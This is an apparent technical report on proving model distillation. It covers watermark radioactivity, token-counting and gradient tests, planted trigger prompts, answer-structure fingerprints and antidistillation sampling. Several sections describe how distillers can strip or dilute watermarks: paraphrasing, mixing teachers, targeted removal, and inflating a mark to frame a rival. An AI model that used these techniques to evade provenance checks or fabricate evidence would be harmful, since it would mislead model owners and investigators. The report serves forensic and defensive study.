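Fine-tuning on a teacher's text makes the student more likely to choose the tokens the teacher chose. Suppose the window "results were" occurs 100 times in the training data, and that an unmarked teacher would have followed it with "strong" and "good" about 50 times each. If only "strong" is on the green list and δ is 2, the teacher instead writes "strong" about 88 times and "good" about 12 times. A student that fits this data will learn to prefer "strong" after that window.

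The student learns preferences only for windows it has seen, not the key or the rule that produced them, because the green list for one window doesn't predict the green list for another. For example, it may have learned to prefer "good" after "results look". Its overall use of "good" can still look normal, so an owner without the key wouldn't know what to look for.

Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, were the first to show that this trace is detectable in a language model. They took the term "radioactive" from earlier work on marked images. They had a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model write 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens in total. The watermark used a green list containing a quarter of the vocabulary, a δ of 3 and a window of two tokens. They then fine-tuned an older Llama model on mixtures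 in which 0% to 100% of the pairs were watermarked. The marked data made little difference to the student's performance on most benchmarks, so its developer would have had no reason to suspect a watermark.

The ordinary detector worked poorly on the student's answers because most windows in them had never appeared in the marked training text, which diluted the signal from the few that had. Sander and colleagues therefore built tests that concentrate on windows the student had probably seen.

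With black-box access, the owner prompts the suspect model with the kind of instructions the teacher writes and collects the answers. The owner then scores a token only if the window of tokens before it is common in the teacher's watermarked text. In the experiment, roughly 10,000 queries produced 1.5 million tokens, of which about 600,000 could be scored.

An owner who has the suspect model's weights can test it without having it generate answers. The owner feeds the teacher's watermarked text into the suspect and checks, at each position, whether the token it would predict next is green. Every position then repeats a context in which the watermark was applied, whereas the suspect's own answers may move away from such contexts. When a tenth of the training data was watermarked and each test scored 250,000 tokens, the average p-value was about 10⁻¹² with the weights and 10⁻³ without them.

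The results also depended on whether the owner knew which of its answers the suspect had trained on.

| Access to the suspect | Training answers known to the owner? | Share of training data with the mark | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | 1% | below 10⁻³⁰ |
| Black-box | Yes | 1% | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Weights | No | 5% | below 10⁻⁵ |
| Black-box | No | 10% | below 10⁻⁵ |

Good logs make the test much stronger. If Alder has linked 600 accounts to a single campaign, it can test Brock's model on the answers those accounts received, even if Brock discarded most of them before training. When the tester had the model's weights and 5% of the training data was watermarked, the average p-value was about 10⁻⁶ if one in a thousand of the tested answers had been used in training, and below 10⁻³⁰ if one in ten had. A comparison method that used no watermark failed when less than about 2% of the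 tested answers had been used in training.

An owner who knows nothing about the training data has to guess its subject and language. Sander and colleagues trained one student on marked English text and then prompted it in several languages. English prompts gave p-values below 10⁻⁵⁰, but prompts in the other languages gave p-values from about 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻², presumably because those languages share few windows with English. Running several such tests and combining the p-values is better than relying on one guess.

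### Counting each context once

The trace in a student is usually much weaker than the mark in the teacher's own text, so the test needs many more tokens. Suppose half of all tokens are on the green list, and the owner scores 10,000 distinct combinations of a window and the token after it. An innocent model should produce about 5,000 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 50. If the suspect produces 5,200, then

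z = (5,200 − 5,000) / 50 = 4,

and p is about 0.00003. The same 52% over 1,000 tokens would be 520 green tokens against an expected 500, with a standard deviation of 15.8. That gives a z of about 1.3 and a p-value of about 0.1, which one innocent model in ten would match. Since the square root of T is in the formula, an excess half as large needs four times as many tokens to reach the same z.

This arithmetic assumes that each token is a separate piece of evidence, which isn't true when text repeats. Suppose a model that was not trained on the watermarked text uses one stock phrase 500 times in those 10,000 tokens, and one word in the phrase is green by chance. If the remaining 9,500 tokens split evenly, the total is 4,750 + 500 = 5,250 green tokens. This gives a z of 5, entirely because the owner counted one chance result 500 times. Counting the repeated combination only once removes the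 false alarm.

Copying from the prompt causes a similar problem. If Alder prompts Brock's model with marked text, the model may quote it back, reproducing Alder's green tokens without having trained on them. The test therefore has to ignore any window that appears in the prompt. When the tester has the weights and feeds the model a long marked text, the test also has to ignore windows that occurred earlier in that text.

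Sander and colleagues tried their test on a student that had not been trained on marked text, for which the p-value should average about 0.5. With these precautions, it averaged 0.42 in the black-box test and 0.46 in the test on the weights. Without the rule about windows in the prompt, the black-box test gave this student an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰. An owner who made this mistake would have seemed to have overwhelming proof against an innocent company, so anyone who relies on such a test should say exactly how they did the counting.

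When the owner counts correctly, a watermark has an advantage over Chen and Du's method, which needs many innocent models for comparison. Because the owner chose the key at random, they can calculate what an innocent model would score and don't need to train one. But "innocent" means only that the model never trained on text marked with this key, so a model whose developer picked up such text from the public web would fail the test too.

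### How well the first test has held up

The 2024 experiment showed how strong the trace was in a handful of students. It didn't measure a true-positive rate, because the researchers trained one student for each mixture of data and repeated the test on different text. *Watermark Basins*, also from Meta, ran the black-box version of the test on 1,200 students, and the test did much worse. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it detected 29% of them when the watermark used a window of one token and 1.3% when the window was three tokens.

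The newer experiment was a harder test because each student learned from only 1,900 reasoning traces and trained through small added adapters that leave the original weights unchanged. In 2024, adapters had already weakened the watermark signal, raising the p-value from about 10⁻³² to 10⁻¹¹. Real campaigns collect far more than 1,900 answers, so the 1.3% figure is probably too pessimistic for a case like MiniMax's, but a distilled model can still pass the token-counting test. *Watermark Basins* proposes a replacement test that compares gradients, which caught 79% and 45% of the same students.

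A longer window makes the watermark harder to detect in a student, because longer windows recur less often. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000 possible windows of one token but 2.5 billion of two. Sander and colleagues measured the effect in students trained only on marked text, scoring 30,000 tokens each time. For the green list, the average p-value rose from about 10⁻⁴⁴ with a window of one token to 10⁻¹⁰ with two and 0.04 with four. For the Gumbel scheme, it also rose with window length, reaching about 0.002 with four tokens. A short window is therefore better for a provider that wants to detect distillation, but Google used four tokens in its published work on SynthID-Text.

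Temperature also affects detection, and a distiller can often set it. With a window of one token and a false-positive rate of 1%, the token-counting test in *Watermark Basins* detected 43% of students when the teacher generated text at a temperature of 1.0, but only 7% at 0.5. At the lower temperature, the teacher more often picks its most likely token regardless of the key.

### Claude's watermark

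In August 2026 Anthropic announced that new Claude models would watermark their text. Its *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes the method as a version of SynthID-Text. The key and "a few words that come before" determine choices that would otherwise depend on a random number. Anthropic doesn't give the length of this window of preceding words. Knowing it would help outsiders judge how well the watermark might pass to a student. In the tests in *Watermark Basins*, counting tokens detected 38% of students of a SynthID-marked teacher with a window of one token and 8% with a window of three, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

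Anthropic's stated reason is European law. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content so that machines can recognise it. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* sets out a voluntary way to comply. About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July, according to the European Commission (2026). Signatories to the part for providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

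The law covers only the EU market, but Anthropic applies the mark worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the mark by region. A mark that appeared only in Europe would have missed most of the distillation traffic Anthropic has complained about, and distillers could have avoided it by connecting from outside Europe.

Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the models that now carry the text watermark, including all the Fable and Mythos models from version 5 to 5.2, Opus from 4.5 to 5.5, Sonnet from 4.5 to 5.5, and Haiku 4.5 and 5.5. The watermark also covers text from Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms, so a distiller can't avoid it by using one of those. However, the older models Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Haiku 4.5 may not carry the mark reliably if the customer changes the temperature or two related sampling settings, as developers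 commonly do.

The watermark is weak wherever Claude has few good options for the next token. "2 + 2 =" has only one good continuation, and only one word can follow "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia". Most code is similarly constrained because a different token might break the program, although comments leave some freedom. Anthropic says the watermark has a negligible effect on the code itself.

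A student trained on Claude's programs would pick up the watermark mostly from the comments and the explanations around them. This limits how well a watermark can detect distillation, because coding was a main target of the campaigns that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax. A student that used Claude only as a grader would pick up even less of the watermark, since a score of 7 out of 10 leaves almost no room for one. Reasoning traces written in ordinary prose are more promising, because they are long and the same step can usually be worded in several ways.

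Anthropic so far offers its watermark detector only in a private preview, to bodies such as regulators, law enforcement, news organisations and independent researchers, and to some companies that must check their own Claude output. PPC Land's *Claude text gains invisible watermarks across 5 Anthropic products* reports that the code's requirement for interoperable detection falls due on 2 February 2027.

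Even an organisation with access to the detector would have trouble using it on a suspect model. The detector estimates whether Claude wrote or helped write a given text. Running it on the suspect model's answers would be the same as the ordinary check that worked poorly in 2024, and the organisation could not select the useful windows or leave out the repeated ones. Anthropic has the key and could run a proper test itself, but others would have to trust its result or persuade it to share the key with an expert.

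### What other providers have deployed

Google was the first large provider to watermark its model's text, and had SynthID-Text running in Gemini by 2024. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson describes SynthID-Text as extremely similar to the scheme he proposed at OpenAI, and says Google has been stingy with access to its detector.

OpenAI never used Aaronson's scheme. He says one of its worries was that customers would dislike the idea and leave for a competitor. That objection is weaker now that the EU requires all providers in its market to mark their output. But Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's watermarking still focused mainly on images and audio. If that hasn't changed, a test of this kind could find a student of Claude or Gemini but not one of OpenAI's models.

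### From a marked model to an accused company

A positive test would be evidence for the third of the five facts, use in training. It would link the suspect to text that Claude wrote, but not to the account that collected it. Anthropic says that the watermark and its key contain nothing that identifies a user, an organisation or a chat. A mark like this would not show how Brock obtained Alder's answers in the earlier example.

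A provider could try to close this gap by putting an account identifier in the watermark, since researchers have built watermarks that carry a short message. This would also tell Anthropic's honest customers apart, and many of them would object. It might not work against a large campaign either. If the text sent to each of the almost 25,000 accounts in Anthropic's June letter about Alibaba had carried its own mark, the average account would have supplied about 0.004% of the text. That is far below 1%, the smallest share in the 2024 results even when the owner knew which answers the student had trained on.

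The exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba all took place before Anthropic announced the watermark, so they would have carried no mark. Failing to find the watermark in Qwen 3.7 would therefore not clear Alibaba, and finding it would point to text that somebody collected later.

Anthropic's two explanations of its watermark present it as a way to find out whether Claude helped to write a text, and warn that it is not conclusive even for that. Neither mentions distillation. Researchers at Meta, however, say in *TextSeal* that their own watermark passes to a student model and offers "a practical safeguard against unauthorized distillation". *Watermark Basins* cites Claude's watermark as an example of a mark that could make tests for distillation possible.

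## Testing a suspect model for a watermark through its API

A provider that suspects a closed rival must look for traces of its own watermark in the rival's API answers. Counting favoured tokens often fails because it requires the same token windows to appear in both the teacher's text and the suspect's. *Watermark Basins* describes a test without that requirement, Watermark Basin Alignment. The test compares the suspect's writing as a whole with text the teacher generates under the real key, and checks whether the match is closer than for keys the teacher never used.

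### From the suspect's answers to a p-value

Suppose Alder has watermarked its model's text and believes that Brock trained on Alder's solutions to maths problems. Alder collects maths prompts, splits them into two sets and sends one set to Brock's model. In the experiments, the tester sent 1,900 prompts and scored the first 512 tokens of each answer, about a million tokens in total.

Alder then has to turn this text into numbers it can compare. It uses a small model of its own, the probe, which has never trained on watermarked text. For each answer Alder computes a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction and size of the nudge to each adjustable weight that would make the probe more likely to write that answer. For a prompt x and an answer y,

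g(x, y) = ∇ log p(y | x),

where p is the probability the probe gives to the answer. Alder never applies these nudges. It averages them over all of Brock's answers and compresses the result to 8,192 numbers. If Brock's model has picked up thousands of small preferences from Alder's watermark, its answers should nudge the probe slightly towards the same preferences.

Next, Alder's own model answers 512 prompts from the second set under the real key, then again under each of 999 decoy keys. A decoy is a random key that Alder makes the same way as the real one but never uses for customers' text. Alder also turns each of these 1,000 batches of answers into an average gradient.

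At first all the gradients look alike, because they all come from worked maths solutions. To remove what they share, Alder needs a pool of innocent models, of which the experiments used 43. It finds the 100 directions in which those models' gradients vary most and deletes them from every gradient. If r is what remains of the suspect's gradient and r_k is what remains of the gradient for key k, the score for that key is the cosine of the angle between them:

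S(k) = (r · r_k) / (|r| |r_k|).

A cosine score of 1 means the two gradients point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. Suppose each gradient had only three numbers, and the first was the same for all maths answers. Brock's is (10, 3, 4), the real key's is (10, 4, 3) and a decoy's is (10, −4, 3). The scores are 0.99 for the real key and 0.80 for the decoy, so both look like good matches. Without the first number, the scores are 0.96 for the real key and 0 for the decoy.

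A score means little by itself, since it also depends on the suspect, the prompts and the probe. Alder therefore uses only the real key's rank. It calculates p as Chen and Du do, with decoy keys in place of innocent models. With M decoys,

p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as high as the real key) / (M + 1).

With 999 decoys, the lowest possible p is 1/1,000, which occurs when no decoy matches or beats the real key. To reach 0.0001, Alder would need 9,999 decoys. In the experiments, each key took about 27 minutes on one graphics processor, so 1,000 keys took about 450 hours and 10,000 would take about 4,500. Alder can reuse this work for other suspects, and each one adds less than two hours of processing plus the cost of the queries.

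With decoy keys, Alder doesn't need to find innocent models that resemble Brock's, because Alder tests all 1,000 keys on Brock's own model. If that model never learned from Alder's marked text, the real key is no more likely to rank first than any decoy.

However, this guarantee is an average over all the keys Alder might have drawn, and Alder has only one. *Watermark Basins* tested individual keys on innocent models, at a threshold that should flag 5% of them. The median key flagged 4.3%, but one key in ten flagged about 10% or more, and the worst flagged 23% to 26%, depending on the window length. Some of this spread is due to chance, because the test used only 129 combinations of model and temperature, but chance alone would rarely take the worst key above 13.5%. Alder should therefore test its real key on as many innocent models as it can before it accuses anyone. Even 129 cases are far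 too few to confirm a false-positive rate of 0.1% for one key.

### How many students the test caught

The main experiment distilled one teacher, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model, into students of 24 architectures. There were 1,200 students for each window length, about 50 per architecture. The table shows the share of students that each test detected.

| Window | Gradient test, 1% false positives | Gradient test, 0.1% | Token counting, 1% | Token counting, 0.1% |
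|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 86% | 79% | 52% | 29% |
| 2 tokens | 78% | 66% | 29% | 12% |
| 3 tokens | 65% | 45% | 7% | 1.3% |

These averages hide large differences between architectures. With a window of three tokens and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the gradient test caught 88% of the students built on Qwen3-4B-Instruct and none of those built on Gemma-2-2B. *Watermark Basins* attributes most of the misses to students that failed to learn the maths, and concludes that a distiller can evade the test only by giving up the ability it wanted. That explanation fits most of the weakest students, but the test also missed students that had learned the maths. It caught only 24% of those built on Qwen3-8B-Base, although they solved 87% of the problems in GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths.

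Token counting did better than the gradient test on a few architectures. With a window of one token, it caught 88% of the Gemma-2-2B students, against 7% for the gradient test. A provider could sensibly run both tests, as long as it accounted for the higher chance of a false alarm.

The gap between token counting and the gradient test also narrows when token counting gives more weight to positions where the teacher had several plausible options. For a teacher watermarked with SynthID-Text, at a false-positive rate of 1%, this weighting raised detection from 38% to 68% with a one-token window and from 8% to 22% with a three-token window. The gradient test detected 100% and 96%, respectively.

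Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Leave No TRACE*, used a similar idea with SynthID-Text, scoring only the 40% of tokens where the choice was most open. They fine-tuned three models on each of four watermarked datasets. The p-value was below 10⁻⁸ in ten of the twelve cases, and 0.03 and 0.05 in the other two. They had the advantage of prompting each model with the questions in its training data. A provider with good logs could do the same, whereas the tester in *Watermark Basins* never saw the distiller's prompts.

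A low sampling temperature nearly defeats token counting, but it weakened the gradient test less. When the teacher's text was sampled at a temperature of 0.5 with a window of one token, the test still detected every student at a false-positive rate of 1%. With a window of three tokens, detection fell from 99% to 51%.

### Choosing the subject and the instructions

The test works only if the tester asks about roughly the subject that the student learned from the teacher. *Watermark Basins* tested 100 students trained on one collection of maths problems, using five kinds of prompt, a window of three tokens and a false-positive rate of 1%. The test detected 83% of the students with new problems from the same collection, 38% with a different collection of hard maths problems, 10% with GSM8K, 4% with programming tasks and 1% with general chat, which is the rate expected from innocent models.

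If Alder tested Brock's model on chat and found no watermark, the result would not show whether Brock had distilled Alder's model for maths. Alder could use its logs to choose which subject to test. A tester without logs might try several subjects, but five independent tests, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, have about a 5% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

The test's detection rate also depends on the system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before each question. In the main experiment, the students had the same system prompt in training and in the test. The test detected 88% of students like these with the matching prompt and 45% with a neutral one, using a window of three tokens and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Alder could look for the original prompt in its logs, much as Anthropic says it found a fixed prompt in Alibaba's requests. But Brock may have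 removed that prompt before training.

### How ordinary training hides the mark

Brock would probably mix Alder's answers with other data. With a window of three tokens and a false-positive rate of 1%, the gradient test did no better than chance when 10% or less of a student's 1,900 traces were watermarked. Its detection rate passed 90% when the share reached 75%.

It isn't clear whether the share or the amount matters more, because 10% of this small dataset is only 190 traces. If Brock had two million of Alder's answers in a dataset of 20 million, the share would still be 10%, but the common windows would appear far more often in its model's training data. The 2024 experiment with Llama models found clear signs of the watermark at 10% in a dataset of 100,000 answers, which suggests that the amount matters too.

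Adapter size also made a large difference. All these students were fine-tuned through adapters, and a larger adapter lets training change the model more. Detection rose from 16% with the smallest adapter to 100% with one 32 times the size. A large developer may well train all the weights instead, which would probably make the watermark easier to detect.

Further training on clean data is a bigger problem for the accuser. *Watermark Basins* fine-tuned the finished students on 1,900 unmarked traces about programming and science. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the gradient test then flagged between 3% and 6% of them, about the same share as it would flag among innocent models. After fine-tuning on 1,206 unmarked maths traces in several languages, it flagged between 21% and 33%. Both kinds of training improved the students' scores on GSM8K, so a developer could hide the mark by accident while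 trying to improve its model.

The watermark was much easier to detect after reinforcement learning than after clean fine-tuning. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the test detected it in every student, but with a window of three tokens and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it did so in only about half. The groups had 10 or 20 students each, and the reinforcement learning was very light, moving the weights a total distance of 0.05 to 0.25, compared with 2.7 to 4.8 for the clean fine-tuning. The result is therefore weak evidence that a watermark would survive training by a commercial developer that does far more reinforcement learning.

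Mild compression had little effect on the watermark. Storing each weight in 8 bits, or deleting the smallest 10% of the weights, reduced the gradient test's performance by at most three percentage points. Harsher compression hid more of the watermark but also made the students much worse at maths.

Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, found a similar pattern when they taught a Llama 2 model to produce watermarked text. At a false-positive rate of 5%, they detected the watermark in at least 98% of short passages after compressing the model to 4 bits or deleting half its weights. After 500 steps of fine-tuning all the weights, they detected it in 35% of passages if the training data was general web text and 75% if it was maths. *OpenStamp* (2026), a paper on marking open models, reports that fine-tuning weakened every watermark it compared,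 while compression left them easy to detect. This makes sense, because compression is meant to preserve a model's behaviour, which includes the watermark.

### What the weights can still show

An accuser who has the suspect model's weights can sometimes find evidence that is no longer visible in the model's text. After fine-tuning on programming and science had defeated the gradient test, *Watermark Basins* ran a token-counting test on the students' weights, feeding the students the marked traces they had originally trained on. With a window of three tokens and a false-positive rate of 1%, the test caught 95% of the students.

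The students had apparently memorised those particular traces. When the tester used other text, detection fell by 41 to 87 percentage points, so the result doesn't show that the watermark's general preferences survived. This distinction may not matter much for Alder. If Brock's model has memorised text that Alder's model wrote for the 600 accounts, that is good evidence that Brock trained on it.

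*Watermark Basins* calls this an idealised test, because its tester does not hold the distiller's training data. But a provider that has found the campaign in its logs may hold most of that data. The weights may also be available, since DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen laboratory have published models that anyone can download.

### Deliberate removal

A distiller that knows about the watermark can try to remove it, either from the teacher's answers before training or from the finished student. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, tried both. Their team included a researcher at Zhipu, one of the companies Anthropic has accused, and they used Zhipu's GLM-4 as the teacher. The strongest watermarks were still detectable after simple rewriting of the answers. With two more targeted methods, one applied before training and one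 after, token counting gave roughly the same results as on unmarked models.

Some methods of removing the watermark harmed the student more than others. On MT-Bench, which grades a model's answers out of ten, ordinary distillation raised the student's score from 2.6 to about 4. Students trained on rewritten answers scored between 2.0 and 3.4, so rewriting removed much of the gain from distillation and sometimes all of it. Removing the watermark from the trained student lowered its score by less than 5%.

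*Watermark Basins* found that a distiller can rewrite the traces without making the student less accurate. Students trained on rewritten traces scored above 77% on GSM8K, compared with 68% to 69% for those trained on the originals, perhaps because the model that did the rewriting was better suited to the task. Mild rewriting left at least 90% of the students detectable at a false-positive rate of 5%, while heavier rewriting cut this to a third or less. With the weights and the original traces, a tester could still catch about half of the students after moderate rewriting. With the rewritten traces, which only the distiller would normally have, the tester could catch 87% to 100%.

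Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unified attacks to large language model watermarks*, also greatly weakened the mark, usually lowering scores on three benchmarks by about two points or less. Their students were so weak that these scores had little room to fall, and none reached 6% on the maths benchmark. Yi and colleagues also trained students whose text carried a stronger version of the teacher's mark. Somebody could in principle use this method to make a model look more heavily distilled than it was.

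Some marks are harder to remove. Ma and colleagues put one in the meaning of the reasoning traces instead of in the choice between similar tokens. Paraphrasing made it easier to detect, and interventions strong enough to hide it also ruined the reasoning that a distiller would want.

A distiller that uses several teachers may not need to remove their watermarks. Pan and colleagues trained a student on equal amounts of text from two teachers with different watermarks. The p-value for one watermark rose from about 10⁻²⁸ to 10⁻⁹, and for the other from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.003. Adding more teachers weakened detection further without making the student worse. A developer that collected answers from Claude, Gemini and GPT models to get a better mix of data would get this protection without extra work.

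### What a test of a frontier model would need

The largest student in *Watermark Basins* had 8.2 billion parameters, and each student learned one subject from one teacher. The study also tried three other teachers on a single type of student, with a window of three tokens. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the gradient test detected all the students of the smallest teacher, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 30% of those of the largest, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Those students had even made more passes through the training data than those in the main experiment. Four teachers are too few to show that larger ones are harder to protect, but the main results may not carry over to a model like Claude.

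The watermark's window would have to be short enough for detection to work. Anthropic doesn't say how long Claude's window is, and it could be longer than the three tokens that *Watermark Basins* tested. With a three-token SynthID-Text window, the gradient test caught 78% of students at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Pan and colleagues used token counting and could not find a SynthID-Text watermark in a million tokens of a student's text when the window was two tokens or longer.

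Alder would also need to see enough of the text that carries the watermark. The student models in the experiments wrote out their reasoning before the answer, so the 512 tokens that the tester scored were probably mostly reasoning. If Brock hides its model's reasoning, as Alder does, Alder will get only a final answer or a summary. A long prose answer might still carry enough of the watermark to detect, but a short program probably wouldn't.

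The test can work only if watermarked text made up a large part of what the suspect model learned about the subject, and if later training left the trace detectable. Both are doubtful when a developer uses several teacher models and keeps training on its own data. Alder could improve its chances by testing Brock's model soon after release, on the exact subject of the queries in Alder's logs, and by testing earlier versions if Brock still sells them.

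Alder's part is easier. It has to generate 1,000 batches of reference answers, or 512,000 answers for each subject, which is a small job for a company that serves millions of requests a day. Only Alder can generate them, because the decoy keys have to go into the software that runs its model. An outside expert would need Alder's help to repeat the test, but could ask to choose the decoys and to score all 1,000 batches without knowing which one came from the real key.

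## Planted fingerprints and deliberately altered answers

A sampling watermark consists of many thousands of tiny preferences, and a student may learn too few of them for a test to detect. An owner can instead plant something coarser, such as a peculiar answer to a secret question or a pattern in ordinary answers. A student can learn such a fingerprint only if the distiller's prompts elicit it.

### Secret questions with planted answers

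The owner plants a trigger by fine-tuning the model to give a strange reply to a prompt nobody else would send. Alder might teach its model to answer a random-looking string with a particular Japanese phrase. An unrelated model has almost no chance of giving that reply, so a match would be strong evidence.

Triggers work well against someone who steals the weights, because a copy of the model has the same trained responses. But a student learns only from the answers the distiller collects, and a distiller who wants a model good at maths will send maths problems. In *The Shape of Ownership*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried four kinds of trigger in a small Qwen model. For each kind, they trained seven students on 1,000 of the marked model's answers, varying the proportions of maths problems and general instructions.

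| Trigger | Secret prompts | Planted replies from the marked model | Planted replies from any student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-looking strings with one fixed reply | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Ordinary questions with assigned replies | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Ordinary instructions with unlikely replies | 1,024 | 689 | 0 |
| A particular relation between turns of a conversation | 95 | 95 | 0 |

Alder could choose a question that distillers were likely to ask, but then its ordinary customers would ask it too and get the strange reply.

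### PROSE: a fingerprint in how answers end

Sun and colleagues' method, PROSE, puts a mark in how a model ends its answers on one subject. It uses abstract meaning representation, which turns a sentence into a graph of its concepts and the relations between them. After the software replaces specific words and numbers with general labels, the same graph fits both "After combining the amounts, the result comes to 42" and "The result comes to 42 after the values are added".

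The owner picks a subject and four of these structures, and keeps the structures secret. Another language model writes answers on that subject that end in one of the four, and software discards any whose last sentence doesn't match the structure closely enough. For maths, the researchers fine-tuned their model on 500 of these answers and 500 ordinary answers to general instructions, so that it would learn to use the structures only in maths answers.

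To test a suspect model, the owner sends it 100 new maths problems. A language model then judges whether the last sentence of each answer fits one of the structures. The test needs only black-box access.

An innocent model might sometimes end an answer this way by chance, so the owner needs a threshold. Three unmarked models produced no matches in 100 problems each. After no matches in 100 tries, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or 2.95%. Sun and colleagues therefore allowed for about three chance matches, then added a margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a count of independent events is likely to stray from its average. For a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, this gives

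100 × 0.0295 + √((100/2) × ln 1,000) = 2.95 + 18.58 ≈ 21.5,

which they rounded up to 22 matches.

The students passed this threshold easily. When only 50 of a student's 1,000 training answers (5%) were about maths, 57 of its 100 test answers matched. With 100 maths answers, 78 matched, and with 800, 93 did. The student trained on no maths answers scored 0, and every student scored 0 on general control questions. The researchers also trained a green-list watermark for maths into the same base model, but it failed in all seven of its students. PROSE probably did better because a student can learn one habit from 50 examples, whereas with a green list it must learn a separate preference for each window.

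The threshold is less secure than the formula suggests, because the formula assumes that one match doesn't make the next more likely. A model tends to finish its maths answers the same way, so an innocent model that had learned a similar ending elsewhere could match nearly every time. Three innocent models are too few to show how often that happens. The threshold also applies only to maths. On medical questions, with structures chosen for medicine, the unmarked models matched in 6% to 10% of their answers. Ten matches in 100 would raise the threshold to about 35. An owner could protect itself better by drawing its four structures at random from a larger set and checking whether the suspect uses the undrawn ones just as often, much as *Watermark Basins* uses decoy keys.

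A distiller who suspected this kind of mark could replace the last sentence of every answer with the bare result. Sun and colleagues tested a milder change, translating the marked models' answers into French and back, and still found 79 to 90 matches in 100 on maths. They did not train students on reworded answers.

### Follow-up questions

A provider can also plant a habit without fine-tuning its model. In *Asking Back*, Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues (2026) gave a Llama model a hidden system prompt that made it end its answers with a question about what the user was trying to do. This teacher model did so in 91% of its answers, and students from three model families trained on its answers did so in 81%, 74% and 41% of theirs. When only about a fifth of the training answers came from the prompted teacher, the students asked a question 16% to 32% of the time, compared with less than 2% for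 students of the unprompted teacher. Twenty people who chatted with marked and unmarked versions rated them about equally.

A closing question would be weak evidence against a real suspect, because many chatbots end their answers with one and a student could have learned the habit from any of them. It is also easy to remove with a short script that deletes any final sentence ending in a question mark. Yang and colleagues had some success with a subtler mark, phrases of advice such as "In practice, this works best when", which appeared in 7% to 12% of the students' answers, four to eight times the rate in unmarked students. They did not test whether either mark would survive if a distiller rewrote the answers before training.

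### A watermark inside a mixture-of-experts model

Many recent models use a mixture of experts, in which layers contain several small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. In *WoE Wrote It?*, te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026) hid a watermark in three of these experts. They designed it for cases where the weights are stolen, because a thief who runs the model can leave out a watermark that depends on the sampling software.

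The owner secretly picks the three experts and a fixed green list of a quarter of the vocabulary, then trains the experts to favour green tokens. To check a text, the owner runs it through their own copy of the marked model to see where the router would use those experts. The owner then counts the green tokens that follow those points and compares the total with the number expected from the unmarked model. The threshold should leave about 99% of innocent text unflagged, including human writing and text from other models.

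The researchers also tested whether the watermark passed to a student. They had two marked teachers, OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, each continue 40,000 passages of web text, then trained a Llama model without experts on each teacher's output. The detector flagged 79.2% of the texts by OLMoE's student and 81.1% of those by DeepSeek's, compared with 1.4% and 1.3% for students of the unmarked teachers. Those students learned from the same prompts and nearly the same teachers, so the watermark is the most likely reason for the difference.

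The percentages apply to single texts. One flagged text from Brock's model would be weak evidence, since the detector flags roughly one innocent text in 70. But Alder could collect 100 texts. If the detector flagged 80 of them, when it would flag only one or two from an innocent model, the result would be very hard to explain as chance.

The result is also relevant to ordinary distillation, because a student learns from text in the same way whether its developer stole the teacher or paid for access to it. However, these students trained only on marked text and had no further training afterwards. Paraphrasing also weakened detection, which fell to 35% for OLMoE and 57% for DeepSeek when another model reworded the marked models' own texts.

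This watermark raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to another model, by 16% for OLMoE and 13% for DeepSeek. Alder has less reason than the victim of a theft to accept that loss of quality, because it controls its own sampling software and could instead use a distortion-free sampling watermark, which should have little effect on quality.

### Answers meant to spoil training

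Some researchers have tried to make a teacher's answers bad for training instead of recognisable. Savani, Trockman and colleagues introduced the best-known method in *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025). It uses a small proxy model in place of the unknown student. As the teacher generates an answer, the method estimates how training on each possible next token would affect the proxy's performance, and favours tokens that are plausible for the teacher but would make a student worse.

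This leaves little usable evidence. A student that is bad at maths may simply be a bad model, and a distiller can throw out answers that are obviously damaged. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), which proposes a less noticeable method, shows one such answer, which reads acceptably for a few sentences and then repeats one random character. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found that the original method could make the teacher switch languages while answering an English question. The protection may not survive reinforcement learning either. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested the method at three strengths and concluded that distillation defences in general break easily after such training.

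Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, turned the idea into a way of producing evidence. Their software favours tokens that should make a student more likely to use a secret green list. An ordinary green list gives every green token the same boost. Here, if the proxy gives a token a probability q and gives all the green tokens together a probability L, the software adds

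λ × q × (1 − L)

to a green token's logit and subtracts λ × q × L from a red token's, where λ sets the strength. A word that the proxy considers almost certain barely changes. But suppose the proxy is torn between "24" and "26", giving each 40%, and only "26" is green. If L is 0.5 and λ is 140, "26" gains 28 and "24" loses 28, so the teacher will write "26" even if it was 99% sure of "24".

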